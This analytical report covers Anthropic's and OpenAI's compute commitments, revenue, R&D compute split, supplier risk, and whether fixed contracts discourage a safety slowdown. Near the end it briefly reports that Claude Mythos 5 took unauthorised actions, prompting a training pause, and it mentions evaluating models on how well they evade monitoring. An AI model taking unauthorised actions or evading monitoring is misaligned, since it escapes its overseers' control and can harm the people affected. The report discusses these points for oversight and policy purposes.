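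Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than OpenAI's. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew from $13 billion to just over $40 billion in a year.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI earned more from its compute than Anthropic did. OpenAI had about $21 billion of annualised revenue, or around $11 billion per gigawatt, while Anthropic had about $9 billion, or around $6 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic has probably overtaken OpenAI since then, because OpenAI plans to spend about $1.40 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2026, while Anthropic spent 57 cents in the first nine months. Anthropic's lead is therefore less than a year old, and it depends heavily on demand for coding tools, which OpenAI also sells.

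Revenue may also be a poor measure of what OpenAI's extra capacity is worth. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to research and development, which could lead to better models later. It also serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. These users take up compute and bring in little revenue, though some may later start paying.

OpenAI's lead in compute spending is shrinking. Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. That would be 57% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion, up from 42% in 2025. Neither growth rate can last long, since after two more years at those rates each company would be spending about $450 billion a year.

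On balance, the evidence favours OpenAI's claim for 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic had to turn work away or provide poor service. The claim is much weaker for later years. Anthropic relieved much of the shortage by buying more compute, at a cost of perhaps $1.7 billion in the third quarter, which is small compared with its lead in revenue.

OpenAI would also have more to lose if compute became plentiful. Its disclosed deals through 2030 equal about 15 times its annualised revenue as reported in September, compared with about seven times for Anthropic. Bernstein thinks the companies most at risk would be the specialist cloud suppliers, which borrow at high rates and depend on continued demand for rented capacity.

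## What the commitments show about spending on frontier AI

Some people read totals like $517 billion and $900.9 billion as the cost of training Claude, or as a forecast of how capable AI will become. Others think that only Anthropic will lose money if the spending doesn't pay off, or that the bills are so large that the company could no longer afford to slow down for safety.

### Training, research and serving customers

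Research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took an estimated third or less, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers, or 27% of the bill, fits that estimate and would leave $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research and development.

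The split was more even in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. On these figures, serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and 15 cents in early 2026. Some of that drop may come from accounting, because the 2025 estimate relies on second-hand reports of the company's projections.

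Research and development covers much more than training the models that Anthropic releases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. That count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

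Anthropic could do 10²⁶ operations very quickly. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. At that rate, the whole fleet would need about two and a half days:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.19 million × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 210,000 seconds

Ten such models would take the fleet 24 days. If chip time divides the same way as the money, research and development had the equivalent of about 130 days of the fleet's time in the first half of 2026, and the ten models would use less than a fifth of that.

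The largest models probably need more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN discussion, points out that Kaplan's word "most" means Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, could exceed the limit. Nesov guesses that the next one will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same fleet more than a month.

The rest of the research budget pays for work that customers never see directly, such as experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models. Anthropic has published one snapshot of how it uses its research and development compute, for 13–20 July 2026. Research done by AI systems used about 12% of that compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

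The commitments are an even worse measure of training spending than the 2026 bill. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, so it can decide in 2029 how much of that year's capacity goes to customers. Most of what it owes after 2036 is for buildings and power.

### Spending and capability

Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. Algorithms have improved at least as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach a given level of capability with a sixth of the training compute after one year and less than 3% after two.

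The two effects multiply, so if all the extra money went into training at a constant price per operation, Anthropic's effective training compute would grow 24-fold a year. Better algorithms would account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper and faster chips would increase the growth further.

Kaplan's disclosure supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes how much Anthropic has gained from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored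 149.

These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure text prediction on different data. They show that a developer can get very different results depending on how it allocates its compute. They don't show that compute is unimportant, since reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it.

According to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimates that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models have fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in measured capabilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

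Comparing companies also suggests that spending and capability are only loosely linked. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025 and planned to spend far more in 2026. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on its capability index in November. OpenAI spends much of its money serving users who pay nothing, so the two companies may be closer in research spending than in total spending.

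Anthropic could not necessarily make the same progress for much less money, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, still describes compute as an important foundation for AI research and development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training method that looks promising on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers can only find out by running it. Some of the sixfold yearly gain therefore depended on the compute that developers used for experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the gain would shrink if they halved their experiments.

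Efficiency also hasn't reduced total spending. Axios describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it overall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) summarised a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. A large part of future spending could therefore go to serving more customers with models no better than those of a rival that spends less.

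This also matters to regulators, because some rules use training compute to decide which models to cover. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. IT之家 reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also expects AI systems to do more of the work on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

### Who else carries the risk

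Anthropic's suppliers, their lenders and its own investors would all lose money if it could not pay. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's supply contracts with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly contract value compared with revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 23 times |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
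| Amazon | 1.5% |

The percentages are not shares of revenue, because most of the contracts will add to the suppliers' sales. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic paid the full fee of $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other sales did not change, Anthropic's share would rise to about half. Its share of Nscale's revenue would be about 96%.

Amazon could lose Anthropic as a cloud customer with little damage to its sales. Even if Anthropic took all 5 gigawatts at the price implied by OpenAI's Trainium deal, the contract would equal only about 4% of Amazon's revenue. Amazon is more exposed as an investor. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about 33% of Amazon's 2025 revenue.

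The suppliers with the highest ratios also differ in how well they could cope. SpaceX could use the GPUs for its own models. Akamai and Broadcom have established businesses to fall back on, though Broadcom could also owe money under its guarantees on the leased chips. Nscale has almost nothing else to rely on, and its lenders would probably end up with the chips.

The US securities regulator's questions to SpaceX in May and Moody's warning about Broadcom's guarantees each concerned a single supplier. Neither addressed what would happen if several suppliers lost the same customer at once.

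Investors would struggle to add up that exposure from company filings. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords, and found only four that both sides name in their 2026 filings. Eight are named only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the other company's filings, and two in neither. Alphabet, for example, refers to its customer only as "a private company". Someone who owns shares in several of these companies, or a fund that lends to them, may depend on Anthropic more than any one filing shows.

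A general fall in demand for AI could also cause the losses to occur at the same time. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also sell to OpenAI, and such a fall would weaken both customers.

### Fixed bills and slowing down for safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the leading AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Within days, Anthropic published measures of its own AI research, including how it divides its compute (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Six weeks after Amodei's call, Anthropic disclosed hundreds of billions of dollars in new computing commitments in its prospectus.

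Mowshowitz, who criticizes the prospectus's treatment of safety, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, Mowshowitz writes, but wants the rest of the industry to join any broader slowdown. Mowshowitz also describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and writes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Kaplan wrote in December that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic keeps people in charge of the process, but competition will make that harder.

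The compute contracts add to the pressure because their minimum-spend terms and chip leases mostly prevent Anthropic from saving money by pausing research and development. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027. If research and development still takes 73% of its compute, a one-month pause would leave about $4.3 billion of capacity idle. The pause would not increase the bill, but with cancellable capacity Anthropic could have saved some of that $4.3 billion. None of the exit terms described in reports on the cloud minimums covers a pause for safety.

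Anthropic could afford the idle machines for a while. Six months of them would cost about $26 billion, a tenth of the roughly $265 billion it had available after its share sale. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

Losing customers would hurt much more. To meet its commitments and keep its margins, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $193 billion a year through 2030, and customers can switch quickly. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. A company with lower fixed costs could accept a year of weak sales more easily. This is the best argument that the contracts discourage a slowdown, and it applies mainly to a long pause that rivals don't join.

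The main counter-argument is that Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve customers with its existing models. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute for serving customers supported about $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would need customers for about 15% of its research capacity to cover the cost of all of it. It would probably have to cut prices to sell so much more at once, but it was short of compute for most of 2026, and demand for tokens was growing faster than supply. A pause in research might even raise profits for a few months.

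The argument gets weaker with time. Customers pay for Claude because it is among the best models available, and they would pay less once rivals released something better. In a coordinated slowdown, rivals would stop too, so Claude would stay among the best for longer. Large commitments therefore give Anthropic a financial reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a unilateral one, in addition to any safety reasons.

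In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic already owed minimum payments to Google and Amazon at the time. Nesov also mentions that Anthropic has delayed a large training run until January 2027, and links to a post by Amodei about voluntary steps towards a slowdown.

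Both examples show that fixed bills don't rule out a short delay. They are weaker evidence about a long one, especially after late 2027, when committed payments rise to an average of $117 billion a year. The summer pause didn't reduce Anthropic's orders. Anthropic signed the Nscale and Lambda contracts, worth about $80 billion together, around the time it disclosed the pause.

AI developers could slow down without switching off machines or cancelling contracts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats how compute is divided as something outsiders could monitor, and the company expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate. EconoTimes gives two examples from that analysis: reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. Moving a tenth of research compute to safety would raise safety's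 share from 6% to 16% without changing what Anthropic owes any supplier.

Such limits would need careful design. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that if developers agreed to restrict only the first stage of training, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. A company with a lot of prepaid capacity would have an especially strong incentive to do that. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next system, with independent evaluators checking the results inside each company.
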